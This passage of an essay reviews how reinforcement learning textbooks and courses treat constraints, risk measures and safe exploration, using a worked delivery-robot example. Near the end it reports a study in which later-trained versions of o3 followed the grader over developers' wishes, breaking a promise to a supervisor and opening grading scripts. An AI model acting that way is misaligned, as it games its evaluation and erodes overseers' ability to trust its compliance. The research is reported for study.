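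Su uses entropic value at risk, or EVaR, instead. EVaR takes the exponential-utility score, adds ln(α)/β for a chosen worst fraction α, and uses the β that gives the highest result. Su proves that for undiscounted total reward, both exponential utility and EVaR have stationary, deterministic optimal policies, as in an ordinary MDP. Su also describes EVaR as a close approximation to CVaR, but it can be much more cautious. For a single trip, the short route scores better under CVaR once the worst fraction exceeds 20%, but under EVaR only above about 60%.

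Another approach is to enlarge the state, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz do, though this makes the problem larger. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add a running total of past rewards, which they call stock. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's example, the stock after the first step is 0 or 1, and the agent needs to know only that to choose the opposite. With stock in the state, stationary policies are again good enough for many criteria, including CVaR. Ávila Pires and colleagues used the idea to train one agent that can play the video game Pong to a range of chosen scores.

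Specialists have made mistakes with CVaR too. A popular 2015 method for calculating it adds the current risk level, rather than the past rewards, to the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an example where this method predicts a CVaR of 100 for an action whose true CVaR is 0. In an example from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), a policy would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same risk level to be optimal for three starting risk levels. An author writing in 2010 or 2018 had good reason to leave CVaR out of an introductory book.

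The same excuse doesn't apply to limits on expected cost or to exponential utility. Derman's 1970 book had already explained how to solve problems with such limits, and Bertsekas covered exponential utility in an exercise. Both topics would fit in a few pages.

### Penalties in games and simulators

Many textbook examples suggest that penalties work well enough to make constraints unnecessary, though none of the textbook authors says so. Sutton and Barto, for instance, use negative rewards for falls, collisions and flat batteries. Adjusting such penalties by trial and error is reasonable in a game or a simulator, because a failure wastes only computer time.

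In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) tested penalties in such a setting. They trained a video game character to reach a goal. On the way, the character had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. For each requirement, they tried seven penalties, from a tenth of the scale of the main reward to ten times that scale.

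With only the marker requirement, all seven penalties produced acceptable behaviour, and several also gave good results on the main task. With two requirements, only two of the 49 combinations of penalties worked, and with three, none of the 343 did. The character ignored a requirement when its penalty was too low and neglected the goal when the penalty was too high.

Roy and colleagues then stated the requirements as constraints. Each cost is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so each limit is the maximum percentage of the time the behaviour may occur. A designer can set this limit without knowing the scale of the reward, and the algorithm adjusts a multiplier for each limit during training. This worked when they imposed the requirements one at a time. With five at once, the character learned to obey all of them but never to reach the goal.

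Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the character reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and letting that requirement's multiplier increase the weight on the main reward. The character then met all the requirements and reached the goal within 10 million training steps. The unsuccessful search with three penalties had taken about a billion steps. They also got good results in a larger and more realistic game world, with four behavioural requirements and up to 50 million steps.

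The comparison is somewhat biased against penalties, because an experienced engineer would refine promising values instead of working through a fixed grid. The experiments are also weak evidence of how other designers would fare, since Roy and colleagues chose all the limits themselves. But Vamplew and colleagues similarly report that, for agents that avoid side effects, finding a safe policy was sometimes much harder and slower with a single reward than with several.

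These results weaken the case for relying on penalties even where failures do no damage. A designer can keep trying, but each new requirement still multiplies the number of combinations to try. Roy and colleagues argue that constraints are useful for describing behaviour in general, whereas most earlier research had used them for safety. Researchers who train other kinds of model have since cited their work. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds constraints to an algorithm first developed for language models, cites it alongside several papers on safe training from human feedback.

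### Separate disciplines

The other inferred explanation is the division of labour between fields. Risk specialists worked apart from computer scientists and from one another. According to Su, researchers in finance developed direct measures of risk, economists expressed caution through utility functions, and control theorists planned for the worst case. A computer scientist writing one chapter on risk would have had to combine three bodies of work with different vocabularies.

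There is little direct evidence of how much this mattered. Vamplew and colleagues estimated, around the end of 2021, that multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research. They saw very little of it before about 2013, and said its rapid growth since then had only kept pace with the field. A textbook author might have considered so small a subject marginal. But the estimate comes from advocates of multi-objective methods and doesn't cover research on risk or constraints published in operations research and control journals.

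The textbook authors' own knowledge counts against this explanation. Bertsekas had worked on worst-case control since his doctoral thesis, and Puterman had included constraints in his 1994 book. Tsitsiklis, who proved the hardness results with Mannor, had written *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* with Bertsekas fifteen years earlier. Szepesvári had co-written a paper on reinforcement learning with several criteria in 1998, twelve years before his own textbook. Sutton's 2015 remark suggests that he had considered multiple objectives and rejected them.

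The separation of fields probably influenced what readers expected more than what the authors knew. Puterman and Chan's stated reason, that most of the literature is risk-neutral, is consistent with this. An author who follows the literature trains students in the risk-neutral model, and some of those students later add to that literature. Even papers that depart from the model begin with it. Marthe and colleagues cite Sutton and Barto and Szepesvári for the standard theory, and Ávila Pires and colleagues cite the same two books and Puterman's before introducing their own criteria.

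## How other recent textbooks and lecture notes handle risk and constraints

Six texts published since 2020 provide a reasonable test of whether a first course has room for constraints and risk. If there were no room for them, every general text would leave them out.

The newest is *Reinforcement Learning: Foundations* (Mannor, Mansour and Tamar, 2026), which grew out of an advanced undergraduate course at Tel Aviv University and the Technion. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is a free draft on the mathematical theory. *Control Systems and Reinforcement Learning* (Meyn, 2022) approaches the subject from control engineering, as Bertsekas does. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025) is a broad survey that extends to language models. The operations researcher Warren Powell wrote *Reinforcement Learning and Stochastic Optimization*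 (Powell, 2022) partly for readers new to the field. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) focuses more narrowly on the whole distribution of returns, but develops its theory from the beginning.

| Text | Constraints | Risk | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannor and colleagues | Not among the publisher's listed topics | Not listed | Not listed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | No heading | No heading | No heading |
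| Meyn | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Murphy | A remark | No heading | No heading |
| Powell | Sections in five chapters | Sections in two chapters | No heading |
| Bellemare and colleagues | No chapter | Part of the chapter on control | No chapter |

Mannor, Tamar and Meyn have all published on risk, so the gaps in their two books can't be due to ignorance. Mannor proved hardness results for variance with Tsitsiklis and regret bounds for constrained exploration with Efroni and Pirotta, and Tamar has published on learning policies for CVaR. Yet the publisher's description of their book lists dynamic programming, function approximation, policy gradients and regret without mentioning risk or constraints, though the book may still contain a remark or an exercise on them. Meyn co-wrote the 2002 paper on risk-sensitive control that Szepesvári cites in one sentence of his book. In the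 introduction to his own textbook, Meyn asks for some guarantee about the probability of disaster in applications such as robotic surgery, but no heading in the book covers this.

### What the general texts offer instead

Murphy discusses constraints briefly under reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way its designer did not want. He gives the example of the paperclip maximiser, which does harm because its user "forgot to specify various constraints". As a possible solution, he points to assistance games, in which the agent has to work out what a person wants. He does not give a model for specifying the constraints explicitly.

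Murphy's chapter on exploration uses "risk" in the statistician's sense of expected loss, averaged over the models the agent considers possible, so an agent that minimises it is risk-neutral.

Murphy also uses a constraint in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from records of an earlier policy. The new policy must stay within a set distance of the old one, because the agent's value estimates are unreliable for actions that rarely appear in the records. The designer can instead subtract a multiple of the distance as a penalty. Both methods keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which is a sensible precaution if that behaviour was safe. But if the recorded delivery robot always took the short route, where it breaks something on one trip in ten, the new policy will stay close to that behaviour too.

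Agarwal and colleagues come closer to teaching constrained MDPs (CMDPs), but they do not cover them. They derive the linear programme over occupancy measures and show that its feasible set contains exactly the measures that some stationary policy can produce. Adding one more inequality to this programme would turn it into a CMDP. They then mention a second way to get a policy from the solution, by taking the action with the largest occupancy measure x(s, a) in each state. This works for an ordinary MDP because every action that an optimal solution uses is optimal.

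With a limit, the same shortcut of always taking the more frequent action can be dangerous. In the version of the robot example with a workshop, the best constrained solution had 5 discounted short trips and 4.55 long ones. The shortcut would therefore always take the short route, which causes about 0.92 discounted breakages and exceeds the limit of 0.5. A student who added the inequality without learning why the policy must randomise could easily make this mistake.

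Agarwal and colleagues devote five chapters to exploration, but their learning models don't account for damage. In the episodic setting, the agent returns to a starting state after every episode. For problems that never end, they say it is often natural to let the agent end an episode at any time. A robot that had fallen down a lift shaft could then start again on the ground floor. In another setting, the learner can request a sample of what happens after any action in any state, including stepping into the shaft. These assumptions let theorists study how much data an agent needs without considering the damage that collecting it might cause. Szepesvári's assumption of a finite diameter serves a similar purpose.

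Powell's book shows that a general text can include both constraints and risk. It covers chance constraints in Chapters 2 and 4, gradient methods for constrained problems in Chapter 5, constraints on decisions in Chapter 9, and policies with modified constraints in Chapter 13. Chapter 9 also has a section on "uncertainty operators", Powell's name for the expectation and its alternatives, such as a worst case or a risk measure. "Managing risk" and "Evaluating risk-adjusted policies" are in Chapter 19 of 20, which a short course may not reach.

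A constraint-modified policy plans with a simple model but tightens the model's limits by a margin, which is then tuned in a simulator. Suppose the robot has to make four trips on 6 units of charge, as in the constrained rollout example. A slow trip earns 6 and uses 1 unit. A fast trip earns 10 and normally uses 2 units, but one in five uses 3.

A robot that plans with the normal figures and checks its charge after each trip will start with a fast trip. If that uses 2 units, it makes another. The second trip uses 3 units with probability 0.2, leaving 1 unit for two slow trips, which is not enough. The robot is stranded in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of runs. If it plans to keep 1 unit in reserve, it makes one fast trip and three slow ones, always finishes, and earns 28. Without the reserve, it earns 32 in 64% of runs. The designer can get both figures from the simulator but still has to decide what value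 to assign to a stranded robot.

Powell probably includes chance-constrained programming and robust optimisation because each is a research field in its own right, and the book aims to bring the fields that study sequential decisions, of which Powell counts at least 15, into one framework. This aim doesn't lead to the inclusion of constrained MDPs in the same way. Powell marks the section on linear programming for dynamic programmes with a double asterisk, which also marks sections of proofs, and no heading connects it with limits on expected cost.

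### One extra line in a linear programme

Adding a constraint takes little teaching time in Aditya Mahajan's notes on stochastic control. The chapter *Linear programming formulation* presents the linear programme for values and then its dual, the programme over occupancy measures. Mahajan lists nine facts about the dual without proof, with a reference to Puterman, then points out that constraints are easy to add in this formulation and adds one.

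In the section on constrained MDPs, Mahajan states the problem, gives the linear programme and adds one sentence of explanation. The programme differs from the dual only by an added inequality of the kind that capped the robot's discounted breakages. Mahajan writes that the formulation follows immediately once we interpret x as an occupancy measure, and refers to Altman's book for details. A lecturer who has already covered the dual could present this in a few minutes.

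Teaching what the new line does takes longer, because some of the nine facts no longer apply. A corner solution need not give a deterministic policy, because the limit adds a row and so allows one more positive variable. Szepesvári's two-state example shows that the best policy can also depend on where runs start, even when every state has some chance of being the first. The notes contain no warning about either change.

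Adding a constraint also makes the scale of the occupancy measure matter. Mahajan defines the measure with a factor of 1 − γ, so that it adds up to 1, but the flow equation in the programme fits the version without this factor, which adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9. The difference doesn't matter in an ordinary MDP, because multiplying every frequency by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. But if a student uses frequencies that add up to 1 and keeps the robot's limit of 0.5 discounted breakages, the constraint 0.1x ≤ 0.5 always holds. The robot then always takes the short route and breaks twice as much as the owner allows.

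The printed flow equation also lacks a sum over actions. Applied to each route separately, it gives x = z = −1.25, and a student who tries the robot example will notice that the number of trips can't be negative. One worked example of this size would show all of these points. Teaching constrained MDPs properly would therefore probably take one lecture and an exercise, as long as the course already includes linear programming. Agarwal and colleagues, Meyn and Powell all have a section on linear programming, so their books already contain most of the material needed.

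The estimate covers planning with a known model. Learning under a constraint is a much larger subject, and specialists have written separate books on it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* has 116 pages on a single criterion and bounds both regret and constraint violation. It starts with ergodic MDPs, in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does. It then moves to weakly communicating MDPs, in which the agent can always find a way back to any state that matters in the long run, but neither class includes the robot near the lift shaft.

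### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Some general courses have recently begun to cover risk through distributional reinforcement learning. In *Distributional RL*, Poupart (2025) tells students at the University of Waterloo that the method "enables risk sensitive objectives" and gives formulas for the mean minus a multiple of the variance and for value at risk. In a 2023 lecture for a general course at MIT, Bellemare also covered conditional value at risk (CVaR) and showed a robot arm that grasps objects more or less cautiously depending on its risk preference. Barto endorsed the textbook by Bellemare and colleagues as "a significant enhancement that opens a new range of applications".

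The method starts from the same recursion as the Bellman equation but leaves out the averaging. If Z(s) is the random return from state s, then

Z(s) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′)

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. To update its prediction for a state, the algorithm takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies every outcome by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the results according to how often each transition occurs.

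Suppose the delivery robot makes two undiscounted trips by the short route. For the last trip, the distribution is 11 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. Adding the two possible rewards from the first trip gives 22 with probability 0.81, 12 with probability 0.18 and 2 with probability 0.01. The worst 10% of runs consists of the 1% that earn 2 and another 9% that earn 12, so the CVaR is

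(0.01 × 2 + 0.09 × 12) / 0.1 = 11

The same calculation works for any fixed policy.

A learning algorithm has to store the distribution approximately. One popular method, C51, uses 51 fixed outcomes and learns a probability for each. Another fixes the probabilities and learns the outcomes, or quantiles. This approximation can leave out rare disasters. If the robot stores ten quantiles, each the middle value of a tenth of runs, the lowest is 12. The estimated CVaR is then 12 instead of 11, because the stored values don't reflect the runs with two breakages.

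Storing the distribution doesn't make an agent cautious either. Murphy explains that the usual algorithms learn the distribution when they evaluate a policy but use only its mean when they improve the policy. A robot using one of them would still take the short route both times, even if it predicted its chances perfectly. Many researchers use these algorithms because they often learn better, not to limit risk.

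### Why CVaR needs an extra state variable

An obvious change is to let the agent choose, in each state, the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. Suppose the robot's owner cares about the worst 15% of runs. A single short trip then scores 11 − 1/0.15, or about 4.3, and a long trip scores 6, so the robot will take the long route on its second trip whatever happened on the first. Given that plan, starting with the short route scores about 10.3 and starting with the long one scores 12, so the robot takes the long route both times and always earns 12.

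The robot's best plan is to take the short route first, then the long route if nothing broke or the short route again if something did. This plan earns 17 with probability 0.9, 12 with probability 0.09 and 2 with probability 0.01. The worst 15% of outcomes average 13, and the overall mean is 16.4. The step-by-step rule does not find this plan because it makes the same choice on the second trip regardless of what the robot has earned.

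In this example, the step-by-step rule does at least find the best policy under nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at each step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* shows that, in general, the standard way of choosing actions can converge to a policy that isn't the best under either version of CVaR. Students who learn the formula for CVaR and a distributional algorithm in the same lecture might reasonably assume that the algorithm finds the best policy under CVaR.

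What makes the problem solvable is another way of writing CVaR. For a worst fraction α,

CVaR = max [b − E max(b − Z, 0) / α]

where the first maximum is over all target amounts b. The expression max(b − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the run's total falls below the target. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall. That is an ordinary expected cost paid at the end of the run, so dynamic programming can handle it if the state includes c, the amount still needed to reach the target. After each reward r, the new amount is c − r, or (c − r)/γ with discounting.

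Let Wₖ(c) be the lowest expected shortfall with k trips left. When no trips remain, W₀(c) is c if c is positive and 0 otherwise. Before that,

Wₖ(c) = min E[Wₖ₋₁(c − r)]

with the minimum over the two routes. For a target of 17, the calculation runs as follows:

1. If the first trip earned 11, the robot still needs 6. The long route provides exactly that, so the shortfall is 0.
2. If the first trip earned 1, the robot still needs 16. The long route would leave it 10 short. The short route leaves it 5 short with probability 0.9 and 15 short with probability 0.1, an average of 6, so it takes the short route.
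3. Starting with the short route therefore gives an expected shortfall of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Starting with the long route would leave 11 to earn, and the best second trip would then have an expected shortfall of 1. The robot starts with the short route.

The last step is to compare targets. Only totals the robot could earn need checking, and those below 12 score at most 7.

| Target b | Best plan | Expected shortfall | b − shortfall/0.15 |
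|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Long route twice | 0 | 12 |
| 17 | Short, then long after a success or short after a breakage | 0.6 | 13 |
| 22 | Short route twice | 2 | 8.7 |

The best target is always a value at risk of the best plan, the outcome at the edge of its worst 15%. An agent that learns distributions could therefore look for the target by switching to the value at risk of each policy it learns, but it can get stuck. A robot that starts with a target of 12 takes the long route twice and always earns 12, so its value at risk is also 12 and it never tries a target of 17. The designer has to make it compare several targets.

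The extra variable is the same idea as the stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues add to the state, and it has the same drawback of enlarging the state space. For a hundred trips, an ordinary table needs 100 entries, one for each trip. If the state also includes the amount still needed, the table needs 10,000 entries for a single target, because there are 2k + 1 possible totals after k trips. When rewards can take any value in a range, the algorithm also has to round the amount, which introduces another error.

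The plan with the best CVaR may not be what the owner means by caution. The robot takes the long, safe route after a success and the risky one after a breakage, when it has fallen behind its target. If it recalculated the worst 15% for the second trip alone, it would prefer the long route and abandon its plan. If it follows the plan, it also breaks 0.11 things on average over the two trips, slightly more than the original limit of 0.1.

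## What a student learns about safety from these four authors alone

Many students read only one reinforcement learning textbook before they start work. Four such students might have read Sutton and Barto, Puterman, Bertsekas, and Szepesvári's 2010 book, respectively. The owner of the delivery robot asks each of them to make it earn as much as possible while breaking at most 0.05 things per trip on average. They know that the short route earns 10 on average and breaks something on one trip in ten, while the long route earns 6 and breaks nothing. The best answer is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin before each trip, which earns 8 on average.

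### Four answers to the same problem

Sutton and Barto's reader subtracts a penalty for each breakage and adjusts it by trial and error. However small the adjustments, the robot switches from always taking the short route to never taking it at a penalty of 40. This threshold is hard to find if the robot has to learn the value of each route from experience. At a penalty of 39, the short route is better by only 0.1 on average, but a single short trip scores either 11 or −38. The robot would need more than 20,000 short trips to reduce the standard error of its average to 0.1, and would break over 2,000 things during them. Chapter 13 of the book teaches methods that adjust action probabilities directly, but with a fixed penalty these also push the robot towards one route or the other.

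*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the same jump in a harder problem, where a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalised for leaving a narrower safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot accumulated huge safety costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A finer search might have found a usable weight between the two.

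A student whose course reached Section 8.9 of Puterman writes a linear programme with one variable for each route and a constraint for the limit. Within minutes, the software returns the best answer, which is one half for each route.

Bertsekas's first chapter teaches the reader to list the allowed controls in each state. A student who treats a breakage as forbidden removes the short route from the list and earns 6 per trip. A better option, also available from that chapter, is to read the limit as one breakage in every twenty trips and add the number of breakages so far to the state. The robot then takes the short route until something breaks and the long route for the rest of the twenty trips. It makes about 8.8 short trips on average and earns 7.76 per trip, nearly as much as the fair coin. It never breaks more than one thing in twenty trips, while the fair-coin robot breaks more than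 one in about 26% of batches.

Szepesvári's book gives the reader good methods for finding the route with the highest reward, which is the short one. It also shows how to estimate a policy's probability of failure, so a careful student can measure 0.1 breakages per trip on the short route and none on the long one. That student rejects the short route and gets a reward of 6. The book doesn't suggest mixing the two routes, although Szepesvári's 2020 blog post would have.

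| Author studied | Likely answer | Pay per trip | Breakages per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto | A penalty below or above 40 | 10 or 6 | 0.1 or 0 |
| Puterman, including Section 8.9 | Half and half | 8 | 0.05 |
| Bertsekas, no breakages allowed | Long route | 6 | 0 |
| Bertsekas, one breakage in twenty trips | Short route until a breakage | 7.76 | 0.044 |
| Szepesvári (2010), after checking the limit | Long route | 6 | 0 |

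Puterman's reader does better in this comparison because the owner set a limit on an average and the odds were known. An owner who wanted a guarantee for every batch of trips would have preferred the Bertsekas reader who counts breakages.

### When nobody knows the odds

In practice, the four students would rarely know the chance of a breakage. Puterman's reader needs it for the linear programme and might estimate it from twenty trial trips on the short route. There is a 39% chance that the robot breaks at most one thing in those trips. If so, the estimated rate is 5% or less, and the programme's solution is always to take the short route, where the robot actually breaks things at twice the rate the owner allows.

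It is safer to work out how many trips without a breakage would be convincing. If the true breakage rate were 5%, the chance of n trips without a breakage would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485, so the student needs about 60 trips without a breakage to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of trips needed is 3 divided by the limit. If the limit is one harmful event in a million trips, the student needs about three million trips without one.

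Even a good route, with a true breakage rate of 1%, would fail this test 45% of the time. The student could allow one breakage, but would then need 93 trips. Restarting the count after each breakage is not valid, because a bad route would eventually pass. The real short route, which has a 10% breakage rate, would pass a single test only about once in 500 attempts, but a student who kept restarting would see 59 clean trips in a row after about 5,000 trips on average.

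Szepesvári's readers are the best prepared for this kind of reasoning, because the bonus in UCB1 comes from a confidence bound. They would have to add a margin to the estimated breakage rate, whereas UCB1 adds one to the estimated pay. The general inequality behind UCB1 would also require more trips than necessary here, about 600 without a breakage, because it doesn't use the fact that breakages are rare.

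The robot can exceed the limit while collecting the evidence, since it would break about six things on 59 short trips. If it can break at most one thing on a short trip, it can again stay within the limit by taking the short route on one trip in twenty, but it would then need about 1,180 trips to make 59 short ones.

A Bertsekas reader who counts breakages avoids most of this. The rule "take the short route until something breaks" limits the robot to one breakage in twenty trips, whatever the odds, starting with the first batch. It depends on the same fact about short trips and on somebody noticing each breakage, and it doesn't help an owner who can't accept even one.

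### Constrained policy optimisation

Counting works for a robot with two routes, but not for one that controls many joints and has to learn how its movements lead to accidents. Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, is the best-known attempt to keep such a robot within or close to its safety limits while it learns. Achiam and colleagues published it a year before Sutton and Barto's second edition, which doesn't cover it. Aviv Tamar, one of Achiam's co-authors, later co-wrote the textbook by Mannor and colleagues.

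CPO improves a policy in small steps:

1. It runs the current policy and records the rewards and the safety costs.
2. It uses these records to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect both.
3. Among policies close to the current one, called the trust region, it picks the one with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the limit.
4. It checks the new policy against the estimates and takes a shorter step if the check fails.

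If the current policy is over the limit and no nearby policy is within it, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

Suppose the delivery robot starts by taking the short route with probability 0.1, and the trust region allows this to change by at most 0.1 per update. The probability rises to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5, the fair coin, without exceeding the breakage limit. It stops there because 0.6 would mean 0.06 breakages per trip, which is over the limit. In practice the estimates would be noisy. On 100 trips with the fair coin, the robot usually breaks between three and seven things, so its estimated breakage rate would often be above the limit.

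A further error arises when actions affect what happens later. The records come from the states that the old policy visited, but the new policy may visit others. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where d is the limit, δ is the size of the trust region and γ is the discount factor. To find ε, imagine following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, and take the largest resulting change in expected cost over all states.

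The bound can be loose. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.05 per trip becomes a discounted total of 5. If δ and ε are both 0.01, the formula allows 14 more, for a total of 19. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always keeps the policy within the limit if the policy starts there and the estimates are exact, but the steps would be too small to be practical. To leave a margin for error, they add to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

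The usual alternative adjusts a Lagrange multiplier gradually during training. CPO calculates a new multiplier at every update, so it can react faster. In one experiment, a four-legged robot trained with a gradually changing multiplier stayed near its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its safety cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO generally kept closer to its limits in these experiments without giving up reward.

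A larger test reversed this result. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei compared CPO with multiplier methods on 18 simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. The robots were allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows results at the end of training, averaged over all 18 tasks and scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the limit, scores 1. TRPO is the standard algorithm that CPO builds on.

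| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO earned more reward than the multiplier methods but exceeded its limit on nearly every task. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement described the multiplier methods as "surprisingly better than CPO, overturning a previous result in the field". Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that their tasks were harder than earlier ones. They also left out the learned safety margin used in the 2017 version and tuned each method by hand, so the comparison may understate what CPO can do. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, the multiplier methods stayed close to the limit but earned almost no reward.

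Later evidence is more favourable to CPO. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses CPO as one of its methods because CPO's family of methods was the most stable in an independent benchmark on operations research problems. Newer methods have also made progress on the kind of task at which the 2019 algorithms failed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that its method broke the limit in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two tasks, one of them involving a four-legged robot, and achieved returns close to the best of the older methods.

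These figures come from trained policies, and some harm still occurs during learning. On one of the two tasks, the violation rate started higher and fell to its low level during early training. Ray and colleagues write that standard methods using neither a model nor stored past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that does teach CPO, warns that a multiplier method may break its limits while the multiplier is still adapting. It adds that physical systems often need further safeguards during training and use.

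A reader of Bertsekas would recognise one such safeguard in the air mission study, where one method combines a multiplier with a list of allowed actions. Before the policy chooses a route, the program removes any that cross closed airspace. The multiplier handles the limit on expected cost.

### What courses teach

What a student learns also depends on which chapters the lecturer picks. Stanford's *Course Description & Logistics* for CS234 has a draft winter 2026 schedule with no session named after constraints or risk. Three session titles include exploration, and a session in the last week of lectures, titled "Alignment, Impacts", may touch on limits. The course has no official textbook.

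Some lecturers do teach from the last chapter of Sutton and Barto. At Southern Methodist University, Hahsler, in *Reward Engineering*, teaches Section 17.4 on reward design along with material from other sources. The lecture covers ways to speed up learning with extra rewards, and the danger that an agent exploits a loophole in them. It doesn't include a constrained problem. One technique, potential-based shaping, changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by a multiple of

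γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ measures how promising a state is. Its advantage is that it never changes which policy is best. For the same reason it can't impose a limit on breakages, because the short route would remain the best policy.

Hahsler also introduces robust reinforcement learning, where the agent plans for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. This protects the owner's income when the breakage rate is uncertain, but it protects the vases only if breakages have a separate limit. If the owner knows only that the rate is at most 20%, the short route still earns at least 9 on average, so a robust robot takes it every time. The long route would earn more only if the rate exceeded 50%.

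A course on Puterman can also miss his pages on constraints. *ISyE 6664* (Gong, 2024) records Hayriye Ayhan's lectures at Georgia Tech, which covered most of Puterman's Chapters 4, 6 and 8. The notes derive linear programmes for discounted and average reward and show how to read a randomised policy off a solution. They have no section on constraints, only a single remark: "Constraints can be added to the LP, while value/policy iteration cannot." A student who remembers this line has everything needed to solve the robot problem. But an early lemma in the notes leads to the conclusion that some deterministic rule always does at least as well as any randomised one, and the student would have to realise that this no longer holds once the limit is added.

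Other courses cover safety. Seoul National University's *Robot Learning* (2026) lists safe reinforcement learning among its topics, but it is an advanced graduate course, and most of its students have probably already studied the standard theory.

### Is a wrong reward the greater danger?

Some AI safety researchers would say that all four students worried about the wrong thing. They argue that the worst failures come from rewards that don't express what people want, and that constraints have the same weakness because somebody has to specify the cost function. Ray and colleagues, who favour constraints, describe this objection as the claim that constrained learning moves the problem without solving it.

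Suppose the sensor that counts breakages in the robot example misses half of them. The short route then appears to break 0.05 things per trip, exactly the limit. Puterman's reader would get a solution that always takes the short route, and the robot would break twice as much as the owner allows. CPO would have the same problem because it too counts only the recorded breakages.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a separate cost is easier to reuse. A reward for assembling one product is of little help with another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. This is a good reason to keep limits separate from the reward. It doesn't show that the people or programs judging the costs will be right, or that a capable agent won't learn to satisfy the judge instead of the rule.

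Researchers now have direct evidence that training can push language models in that direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They asked whether the model did what its developers wanted or what the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want.

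They therefore trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies got documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others got documents that described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
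|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Every copy had been given information about both the grader and the leadership, whose preferences were opposed, so the late version was mostly following the grader's preferences. Both versions also searched for the grader itself, for example by opening a grading script, in up to a third of samples on some tests.

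Højmark and colleagues did not train any model with constraints, so their results apply to the objection only by analogy. The promise resembles a limit on behaviour, and finishing the task resembles the reward. The late version usually kept the promise if it had read that the grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that a limit can work well as long as the model expects someone to check whether it complies. A multiplier method would still depend on this expectation, because it enforces the limit through the same training signal as the reward. A model that has learned to please its grader could treat the penalty for breaking the limit as one more thing the grader scores.

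The effect may differ in size for released models, which do receive safety training, and for tasks other than coding. But the direction of the change supports the critics in areas such as honesty, where only a judge can tell whether a model has broken a limit. Their objection is weaker where a program can check each action before it takes effect. For example, a filter that removes routes through closed airspace works whatever the agent is trying to achieve, as long as the agent can't tamper with the filter and the map is right.

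The ranking of the four students would therefore change if the owner's real problem were a faulty breakage sensor. Puterman's reader did best on the original problem, but that problem gave the costs as numbers, and nothing in the linear programme would lead the student to doubt them. Sutton and Barto's reader couldn't find the fair-coin solution, but if that student had reached Chapter 17, the chapter's warnings about agents that find unexpected ways to obtain reward would be a good reason to inspect the sensor.
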